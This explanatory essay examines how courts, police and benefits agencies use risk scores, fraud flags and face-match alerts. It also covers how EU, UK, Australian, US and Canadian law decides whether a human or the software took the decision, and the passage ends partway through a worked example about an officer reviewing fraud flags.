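# AI decision support and automated decisions in justice, financial integrity and public safety: the safeguards and the line between them

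## What these systems do and who takes the decision

Courts, police forces, tax authorities and benefits agencies decide whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial, keep paying a benefit or stop someone in the street. Many of them now use software to prepare those decisions. The software may score a person's risk, compare a face with photos of wanted people, pick out claims for checking or summarise a file. An official usually has to decide what happens next, and a good deal of the law depends on whether the official really makes that decision.

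*Decision support* means the use of a system whose output (a score, flag, summary, draft or recommendation) informs a decision that a person is supposed to take. An *automated decision* is a decision about someone that takes effect without a person having judged the case. Real systems do not always fit either term neatly. The Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023), a Canadian review, sorts eleven public systems into automated decision-making, decision support, detection and alerts, and procedural automation, and warns that the boundaries can be fuzzy. For example, an alert system is decision support when an officer weighs each alert, but its alerts become in effect automated decisions if the officer acts on every one without judging the case.

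### Why governments want them

The plainest reason for using these systems is volume. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024-25, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog. In the same year, DWP paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP rejects checking every applicant's evidence before payment, on the grounds that this would be inefficient and put honest claimants through extra steps.

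Courts have a different motive. When New Jersey reformed its bail system in 2017, it wanted judges to work from the same risk factors in every case. Before then, release often depended on cash. The New Jersey Judiciary reports that 12 percent of people in the county jails on one day in 2012 were there because they could not post $2,500 or less, while people accused of violent crimes could pay for their release.

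Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts in *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* that automation can bring speed and consistency. Sales also warns that a fast system may be too rigid for an unusual case, and that officials may be unable to explain a system that finds patterns no person would notice.

### Rules, predictions and drafts

The simplest systems apply rules that a person wrote. Sales gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where a computer checks eligibility by "if A, then B" logic without human input. Such a program does not learn from data, and Sales does not count it as AI. It can still take the whole decision, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it raised welfare debts with little human oversight. Automated decisions and AI therefore overlap but are not the same thing.

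Developers build a predictive model by giving a program past cases with known outcomes. The program calculates a weight for each feature from how often it went with each outcome, then uses the weights to estimate a probability for each new case. DWP's model for Universal Credit advances is a predictive model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The National Audit Office reported that in October 2025 this was the only machine learning model DWP had deployed, and that four more were in development and testing.

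Some tools combine the two. A bail score may be based on statistics from thousands of past cases but be used in court as a fixed table of points that a clerk could add up by hand.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can summarise a case file or draft a decision letter, and officials can use them through a chat interface without technical training. Their output is text with no threshold, so it is hard to tell when it starts to steer the reader. If a summary leaves out the one fact that helps the claimant, an official who reads only the summary cannot tell that it is missing.

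### From data to effect

Systems of every type follow the same sequence: data, a score or match, a flag or recommendation, a human action, and an effect on someone. Automation can be used at every stage.

The data usually come from sources that don't single out a particular person, such as airline passenger details, camera footage of a pavement or a court database of old convictions. Software turns these records into a number or a match, and flags a case if the number crosses a threshold. A person chose that threshold, but nobody decides case by case whether to raise a flag. This process is a form of triage, which sorts cases by priority so that some get human attention and others get little or none.

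Triage can determine the outcome of a request without human review. At the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), staff review the advance requests that a model rates as high risk. DWP's public transparency record from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, compares payment times for these requests with those for requests "approved automatically". DWP also states in the record that a human makes all payment decisions, but this can be true only of the requests that staff review.

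The human action may be a court hearing or a click. Automated steps often follow, such as stopping a payment, sending a standard letter and starting a deadline for a reply. If the person affected does not reply in time, they may lose the entitlement.

### Case A: a bail risk score read by a judge

New Jersey's courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points table shared by several American jurisdictions. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, lists the assessment's nine factors, which include age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The points convert into two scores from 1 to 6, for the likelihood of missing court and of a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. A local policy matches the scores to release conditions, so the judge receives a recommendation as well as the scores.

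Before an accused person first appears in court, a judicial officer uses a preliminary version of the score to help choose between a summons, which lets the person go, and a warrant, which sends the person to jail until that appearance. From 2022 to 2024, judges made more than 97 percent of initial release decisions within 48 hours, according to the New Jersey Judiciary. If the prosecutor asks for detention, a hearing usually follows within five to seven days. Without such a request, the judge must release the defendant.

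Fewer than 12 percent of defendants who scored 1 for new criminal activity and were released between 2021 and 2023 faced a new charge while on release, the New Jersey Judiciary told state legislators in 2026. Among those who scored 6, the figure was more than 61 percent. The score ranks defendants well by risk, but nearly four in ten of those released with a score of 6 faced no new charge. The violence flag is a weaker predictor, since about 17 percent of flagged defendants faced a new violent charge, compared with 8 percent of the rest.

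A misleadingly low score can lead a judge to release someone who goes on to hurt a victim, and a misleadingly high one can lead a judge to detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The detained person loses their liberty and perhaps their job, and nobody will observe the mistake, because a person in jail has no chance to prove the score wrong. Even if a court reverses the order, it cannot give back the time, and the average pretrial period in 2023 was 337 days.

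According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the judge also has the facts of the case, the arguments of both sides and details of the defendant's family, work and health. Judges depart from scores, sometimes to be stricter. In Cook County, Illinois, observers for a campaign group recorded judges ordering detention or electronic monitoring for 80.4 percent of people with low scores, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *Community Court-Watching Report Details Second Year of Pretrial Fairness Act Implementation*.

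### Case B: a fraud flag that stops a payment

People generally have to live in the UK to receive Child Benefit. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to 6.9 million families and may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. To find claimants who had moved abroad, HMRC sent records to the Home Office. The Home Office used software to compare them with airline passenger data, without making any predictions, and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than twelve weeks.

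The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) sets out known gaps in the lists. Passenger data record an intention to travel, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure, and someone who flew out and came home by ferry can look like an emigrant. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked payroll tax records first and removed people who were still working in the UK. HMRC had only temporary staff for the full rollout in August 2025. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process.

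Staff now suspended the payment as soon as they opened an enquiry, and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of residence within a month. By October they had done this to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed that 59 percent of them were eligible and that 38 percent had made fraudulent or incorrect claims. According to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data*, one mother lost her benefit over a flight she had not checked in for because she was in hospital with sepsis.

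An error here costs a family £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child, at 2026-27 rates, and the family also has to prove a negative. Claimants who had travelled to European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC completed 76 percent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December. It backdated payments, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

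When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before any suspension. Because of this last change, an honest claimant who is wrongly flagged and replies has to complete some paperwork but no longer loses income.

The advances model used by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a milder case of the same kind. A flag delays a payment that has not yet begun, and the median delay is one day when staff approve the request. The savings are modest. DWP told Parliament that, over three years, staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review, which directly saved less than £5 million. A bank follows the same steps more quickly when it holds a suspicious transfer.

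### Case C: a face-match alert sent to a police officer

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, usually with cameras on a van. The High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how it works. Software turns each passing face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template, and scores its similarity to the template of each person on a watchlist. If a score exceeds a pre-set threshold, the system issues an alert, and trained officers compare the two images and decide whether the match is viable and what to do. If there is no alert, the system deletes the passer-by's template at once.

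On 23 July 2026, live facial recognition cameras at Oxford Circus scanned about 50,000 faces in six hours, using a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 18,100 entries. They produced twelve alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Officers arrested four people, dealt with one in another way and took no action over the other seven. The force had confirmed eleven of the twelve alerts as correct, so a correct match often ends without an arrest. Use is growing, and a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon led to more than 170 arrests, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

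An officer who receives a live facial recognition alert has to act before the person walks away. False alerts are rare. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* counts twelve in a year, from more than three million faces, and none of the twelve led to an arrest. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* counts ten over an overlapping twelve-month period, eight of them for Black people. In four of the ten cases, officers did not stop the person.

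A false alert can still harm someone who is not arrested. In February 2024 the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. As Holgate and Farbey recount, officers doubted the match, but they questioned Thompson anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Even if an officer ends such a stop within minutes, that does not undo it. Thompson later received a settlement.

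### People in the loop, and what they do there

Officials describe all three cases as having a *human in the loop*, meaning that nothing happens until a person acts. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts and a person can stop or correct it, as when a bank's software blocks a card and an analyst later lifts the block.

Neither phrase describes how hard the person thinks. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it did not flag. In its risk assessment for a tool that suggests a matching profile for sickness benefit claims, DWP acknowledged that staff might simply accept the suggestion, according to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion article from early 2025. For advances, DWP tries to prevent automation bias by hiding the score. The employee who reviews a request does not know that the model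 sent it, and some requests are included only as a control group.

Child Benefit went wrong in another way. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand, using guidance. In the busiest week they opened 5,240 enquiries. But the payroll records that would have cleared many claimants now came at the end of the process, so even a sceptical employee had little basis for disagreeing with the match. The fault was in the design of the job, and a more alert employee would not have fixed it.

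The facial recognition system that police use on London streets blurs every face that has not set off an alert. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also means that nobody watching the footage can spot a wanted person whom the software missed.

### Why official policies single out these fields

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's federal policy on government AI lists the administration of justice, law enforcement, the profiling of individuals and the automation of discretionary decisions among the areas that need careful attention. Uses in these areas are more likely to need an impact assessment, though the policy does not treat them all as high-risk. This is probably because the bodies in the three cases can jail people, stop their income or detain them in the street, and people cannot choose a different court or tax office. Some of the harm is also permanent, and the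 Institute on Governance lists reversibility among the four factors that magnify a system's risk.

The Australian policy applies wherever AI will "materially influence" an administrative decision that affects people. This includes decision support, so an agency cannot avoid the policy by having an employee make the final decision. But the policy covers only AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate its outputs. A simple comparison of two lists, like the one that stopped Child Benefit for thousands of eligible families, might not meet that definition.

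## Which step counts as the decision

To judge whether a person had enough of a part in a decision, we first have to settle which step was the decision. HMRC maintained that it had used no automated decision-making when it stopped Child Benefit, because staff suspended each payment by hand. That is right if the decision was the suspension, but if it was the match between a parent and an airline record, software made the decision and staff carried it out.

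European courts have had to decide which step counts as the decision because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Many other jurisdictions have similar default prohibitions, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship.

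### A credit score that was already a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an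 automated decision.

The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that a credit score could itself count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court examined these conditions in turn.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says the word may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The judges concluded that the word was broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will pay. Automation needed little discussion because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The judges assessed the effect on OQ by looking at how lenders used the score. In its question, the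 Wiesbaden court described a lender that "draws strongly" on the score, and it had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges therefore held that a score with such a determining role was itself a decision.

Under this reasoning, the automation and the effect can come from different steps. SCHUFA's software produced the score, and a lender refused the loan. The score would presumably still count as an automated decision if an employee of the lender looked at every application, so long as low scores nearly always led to refusal.

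The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision and so would owe OQ no explanation of one. The lender might owe her an explanation but would generally be unable to give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The broad reading of "decision" closes this gap in protection.

Scoring that plays this role is therefore unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law validly authorised such scoring, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

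A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, found that whether a score is a decision is less clear than the judges thought. It noted that they relied heavily on the Wiesbaden court's account of what lenders do. If a lender treats the score as one factor among many, the score may not be a decision. A scoring company's legal duties then depend on how its customers use the score, which the company may not know.

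### What the person can then find out

A person subject to an automated decision under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), addressed what that means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

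An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK needed the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how they had led to the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough. For example, a company might explain that an applicant would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

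If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

The explanation is meant to let people state their view and contest the result. If a score counts as "only information", the person can still ask for a copy of their data but loses the right to an explanation of how the data produced the outcome.

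### A public employment service

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice, planned to require its advisers to use a statistical model from January 2021. The model estimated a jobseeker's chance of working for a certain number of days within a set period, then sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low chances. Its inputs included age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, caring duties and previous career, but not motivation, debts, addiction or housing. Advisers were to discuss the result with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide on a support strategy.

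In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system unless the service could show a proper legal basis by January. It also considered Article 22 applicable. Internal guidelines left the final say to advisers, but the authority did not regard these as binding and thought some advisers might simply adopt the result, particularly as consultation times had become shorter. A federal administrative court disagreed and lifted the ban. In its view, the model was merely a source of information, and the guidelines and staff training showed that people would decide.

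Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling. As the court later restated its holding, profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides the person who makes the next decision and this significantly affects the individual. Under this test, guidelines that tell advisers to think for themselves can be evidence of how the advisers work, but they are not enough to establish whether the profiling is an automated decision.

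*Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) links SCHUFA to the Austrian employment service case. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so each could say the other was responsible. The employment service both ran the model and employed the advisers, so it could have explained the part each played. This left a much smaller gap than the one that concerned the CJEU, but the Austrian court applied the same test. Public bodies that build their own scoring tools therefore cannot assume that SCHUFA applies only to outside suppliers.

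The same court later set a limit, in June 2026 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order firm had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court ordered the credit agency to explain its logic because the score could be decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reversed the order because nobody had established that the firm had actually made a decision about the man, and the mere possibility of harm was not enough. This is a sensible reading of "decision", but it puts people in an awkward position if they suspect that a score has hurt them and do not know when or where anyone used it.

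### A letter with no decision behind it

Australian judges have instead looked for a conclusion in an official's mind. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, of which about A$335,000 was interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. An officer spoke to him and then keyed some details into a template. The computer system produced a letter, which the officer did not read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office waived only a very small part of the interest, and argued that it had made no decision about the interest before then.

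In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the tax office by two judges to one. The majority accepted that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had thought about the payment date but not the interest, so although the letter was an outward act, it expressed no conclusion the officer had reached about the interest. The majority acknowledged that this might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare.

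Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted that such cases would be rare as agencies automate more of their work. Kerr thought a court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would take it for a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what its staff were thinking. Kerr also noted that some Australian statutes already let a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own.

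The Australian and European courts faced slightly different questions. The Federal Court of Australia had to determine whether an official had used a power to waive interest, while the CJEU had to determine whether a protective rule applied, and the Australian majority conceded that its definition might not suit every issue. The difference between their tests still matters, because if a decision always requires a mental process, an agency can most easily deny that an output was a decision when nobody thought about it. The SCHUFA test depends on the effect on the person, so an agency cannot avoid it by showing that nobody thought about the output.

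### People whom nobody reviews

SCHUFA concerned one score and one refusal, but public agencies often use a series of automated and manual steps, and not everyone goes through the same ones. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, raise five complications in applying Article 22 to such processes. One is selective automation, where a process can have adequate human input in general but none for a subset of people.

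Suppose software rejects the 600 lowest-scoring of 1,000 grant applications and passes the other 400 to caseworkers, who read them carefully. The agency can truthfully report that trained staff make hundreds of decisions, but that doesn't help the 600 rejected applicants, because the software alone decided their cases. Readers can easily miss this in figures for the whole process, such as the average time staff spend on a case.

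The sorting matters less when the people whose cases staff never see get what they asked for, because they have no reason to complain. DWP's model for benefit advances works this way. The applicants it selects get a human review and, if staff approve the request, usually only a short delay. Selection for investigation is probably not a significant decision in a case like that.

A step becomes a decision when the agency attaches a penalty to it, as HMRC did by suspending Child Benefit at the start of each enquiry. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes a Dutch private-sector example, an April 2023 Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling on the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. The court treated both the calculation of "fraud probability scores" and the deactivation of drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud as automated decisions.

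A report that nobody reads is harder to classify, because the software issues no refusal. Imagine a police force that receives 1,000 online reports of harassment a week and has enough officers to read 300. Software ranks the reports by urgency, and the victim in 301st place hears nothing. The force could argue that it has not decided anything about this victim, but courts do recognise decisions that nobody has spelled out. The judges in Pintarich discussed an earlier Australian case in which two organisers wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that when the local council granted one permit, it also refused the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal.

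A better argument for the force is that it could read only 300 reports with or without the software. The shortage of officers explains why 700 people get no answer, but the software determines which 700, and the victim in 301st place would want to contest that. If a low rank always means that nobody reads the report, the rank plays at least as strong a role as the score did in SCHUFA. Whether the effect is significant depends on the report, and it matters most for reports that the software has wrongly ranked as trivial.

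Temporary measures make it harder to identify when a decision is made. Suppose an agency freezes a payment after an automated flag, writes to the claimant and gives them a month to send proof. If no reply arrives, the system closes the claim. The agency may say that the freeze was only provisional and that the claimant's silence ended the entitlement. Silence is some evidence of ineligibility, since a person who has moved abroad may well not answer, but a person in hospital may not answer either. An employee looks at the proof from claimants who reply, but nobody judges whether the others are eligible, so the flag leads to a final refusal once the month has passed. The word "measure" in the GDPR's preamble suggests that even the freeze could count as a decision if its effects are serious enough while it lasts.

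### The argument that a score is only information

SCHUFA and the Austrian employment service relied on much the same defence, and HMRC's denial of automated decision-making is close to it. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. A decision is an act that changes someone's legal position or seriously affects them.
2. A score changes nothing by itself. It only informs the person who acts.
3. That person is free to act differently.
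4. So the decision is the person's act, and the score is not an automated decision.

The definition at the start is close to the wording of Article 22, and there is little reason to dispute it. The claim that a score changes nothing by itself holds when the score is a number in a file that someone reads, but not when crossing a threshold triggers a freeze or removes a case from review, because the score then takes effect without informing anyone's decision.

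The weakest point is the freedom to act differently. An official may have that freedom under the rules but hardly ever use it, because they lack time or information or are reluctant to take the blame. The lower court in Austria inferred from guidelines and training that advisers would judge for themselves, but only evidence of what advisers do could have shown that. In SCHUFA there was a finding about practice, which was that lenders relied heavily on the score.

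A high rate of agreement between officials and a score cannot, on its own, show whether the officials defer to the score or reach the same conclusion independently. People may follow a source almost every time because it is reliable and relevant. For example, a laboratory's finding that a driver was over the alcohol limit leads to a conviction in most cases, but nobody calls the laboratory report a verdict. The phrase "draws strongly" does not distinguish deference from independent agreement either.

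Unlike a defendant, who can question the laboratory's method and ask for a second test, OQ could not find out which factors had counted against her or how much each weighed. The argument is strongest where the official has other evidence, sometimes departs from the score, and can explain the result to the person affected. It covers only people whose cases reach an official.

### Applying the test to the three cases

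SCHUFA does not bind any of the bodies in the three cases, since New Jersey is outside the EU and the UK had left the EU before the ruling. Its test is still useful for finding which step in each case counts as the decision.

The Child Benefit match of August 2025 comes closest to the SCHUFA case. The Home Office produced the match and HMRC acted on it, just as SCHUFA produced a score for lenders. The match assessed where people had travelled, and the GDPR's definition of profiling mentions location and movements. Staff had almost no other evidence to weigh against the match, and losing the benefit for months significantly affects many families. On these facts the match was probably the decision, even though an employee made every suspension. The safeguards HMRC added in March 2026 weaken that conclusion. If a claimant does not reply to HMRC's letter, whether the match is the decision depends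 on whether anyone weighs the evidence before the payments stop.

A bail score is less likely to count as the decision at a New Jersey detention hearing, because the judge has much other information to consider. It would count only if a high score led to detention almost every time. The score is more likely to count as the decision earlier, when a judicial officer uses a preliminary score to help choose between a summons and a warrant. If officers nearly always follow that score, it may determine whether someone spends a night or two in a cell, even if the judge later gives it little weight.

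The face-match alert is the hardest to count as a decision about arrest, since most of the alerts at Oxford Circus did not lead to one. It is easier to count as a decision to stop someone, because without an alert the officers would usually have had no reason to approach that person. Officers did not stop everyone in the false alerts that BBC News counted, and the share they stopped was well short of "almost all cases", but that share depends on police habit as much as on technology. If officers began to stop nearly everyone the system flagged, the alert could become the decision to stop, with no change to the software.

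## How much human involvement makes a decision human

Almost every public system involves an employee, who may only sign a form, click a button or scroll down a list. Once a court has identified the step that counts as the decision, it still has to judge whether the person at that step did enough to make it a human decision. Under data protection law in the EU and the UK, extra rules apply when the person's part was too small. Under the EU's AI Act and government policies in the United States and Canada, the rules depend mainly on how much weight the system's output carries, and they can apply even where a capable official made the final choice.

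### "Solely" in EU law

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing". Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Their example is an employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

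A review can fall short on any of these points. A junior clerk may see that a flag is wrong but have no power to lift it, while a senior officer with that power may see only the score. HMRC's temporary staff probably fell short on the data in 2025, because they suspended Child Benefit before anyone had checked payroll records. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no share of outputs that a reviewer must reject, so a regulator has to look at how reviewers work.

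When police forces and prosecutors use personal data to deal with crime, they come under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 rather than the GDPR. Like the GDPR's rule, Article 11 of the directive applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and it covers those that have "an adverse legal effect" on someone or significantly affect them. Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes rely on a contract or the person's explicit consent, but under Article 11 a police force needs a law that authorises the automated decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

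### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute an idea from EU regulators' guidelines. The statute doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

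The larger change is in what an organisation may do once a decision counts as solely automated. The old rule prohibited significant decisions of this kind unless one of Article 22's three exceptions applied. Now an organisation can generally make them on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, except the new ground of "recognised legitimate interests". It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

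The old approach still applies to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. Such decisions require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law.

A benefits agency that uses no sensitive data therefore no longer needs a law that specifically allows it to automate a decision. The claimant's protection now comes mostly after the decision, so it is weaker against harm that happens quickly. A claimant whose payment is stopped can contest the decision, but still has to cover the rent while the agency considers the objection. However, the old rule gave an organisation without a suitable exception a reason to have an employee look at the output and call the decision human. The organisation can now admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards.

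The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, written before the reform, gives some idea of what "meaningful" requires. Under it, reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other factors. Article 22D lets ministers set different requirements for particular kinds of case by making regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could give agencies useful certainty, but a minister could also use them to approve a very superficial review.

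Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 make a similar change for the police, but only for decisions with an adverse effect. Unlike the general rules, they allow a force to withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who never learns that software made the original decision will find it hard to challenge that decision or the reconsideration.

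### The EU's proposed rewrite of Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller change. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, a proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend several digital laws, would drop the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. It would instead state that an organisation may take such decisions, but only on the three existing grounds of contract, law and explicit consent. A company could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it.

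EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. That description fits the British reform better. If the proposal allows automated decisions on only three grounds, it still forbids them on all others, and the CJEU already reads the current article as a prohibition.

EDRi's complaint about contracts is stronger. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, and having an employee decide is an obvious candidate. The rewrite would remove that argument. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The change would affect courts, police forces and benefits agencies less, because they seldom rely on a contract with the person.

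The national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have changed course on this more than once. Their first compromise text, from February 2026, deleted the Commission's change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* reports the deletion and supports it. A draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, brought back part of the change. It restored the right not to be subject to such decisions but kept the new rule on contracts. Its preamble adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but the comparison does not include having an employee decide the case. The draft also postpones any matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive until after the GDPR amendments have passed.

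Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that ambassadors discussed a later compromise on 7 October without adopting it, and agreed on a revised mandate on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The June wording on Article 22 is a guide to governments' thinking, but it may differ from their final position because they kept amending the GDPR provisions after June. Article 22 does not seem to have been a main point of dispute in October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises the mandate's changes on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting without mentioning automated decisions.

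The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and Rudl expects one in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. Rijo reports that the campaign group noyb rated 248 of those from the centre-right European People's Party as weakening privacy. That count covers the whole package, so it shows little about Article 22. The existing article applies until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

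None of the versions published up to June would change the word "solely". Even if the exceptions change, regulators and courts in the EU will probably still have to decide when a reviewer's involvement is too small to count.

### Rules that depend on the system's influence

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including tools that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Its function must also be limited, such as to a narrow procedural task or preparation for someone else's assessment. A program that sorts incoming letters by subject might qualify for the exemption.

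"Preparation" could describe almost any score, but the exemption does not cover listed systems that profile people. These are always high-risk, so a supplier cannot argue that its fraud score only prepares for an officer's decision. If a system does not profile anyone, the supplier itself assesses whether the exemption applies. It does this before the system goes on the market, when it can only guess how much officials will rely on the output.

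A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21 (Executive Office of the President, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*), requires American federal agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even when an official makes the final decision, because its score can still be the principal basis for that decision. However, an agency may argue that its officers treat the score as one factor among several, and the agency itself determines whether the system is high-impact, through a process that its chief AI officer oversees. The memorandum does not cover state courts, including New Jersey's.

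Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has the widest reach of these rules, despite its name. It binds federal departments and covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", including programs that only apply fixed rules. A simple comparison of two lists, like the one behind the Child Benefit suspensions, would probably be covered if a Canadian department used it to decide claims. The directive applies regardless of how attentive the human reviewer was. It covers trivial tools as well as serious ones, and relies on a scale of impact levels to separate them.

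### One officer and 160 flags

An example with invented figures shows how differently these rules treat the same work. A benefits agency uses a machine learning model to flag claims that look fraudulent. One officer reviews 160 flags in an eight-hour day, at three minutes each and with no breaks. The payment stops if the officer confirms the flag and continues if the officer rejects it. The officer rejects 1 percent of flags, or eight of the 800 reviewed in a five-day week.

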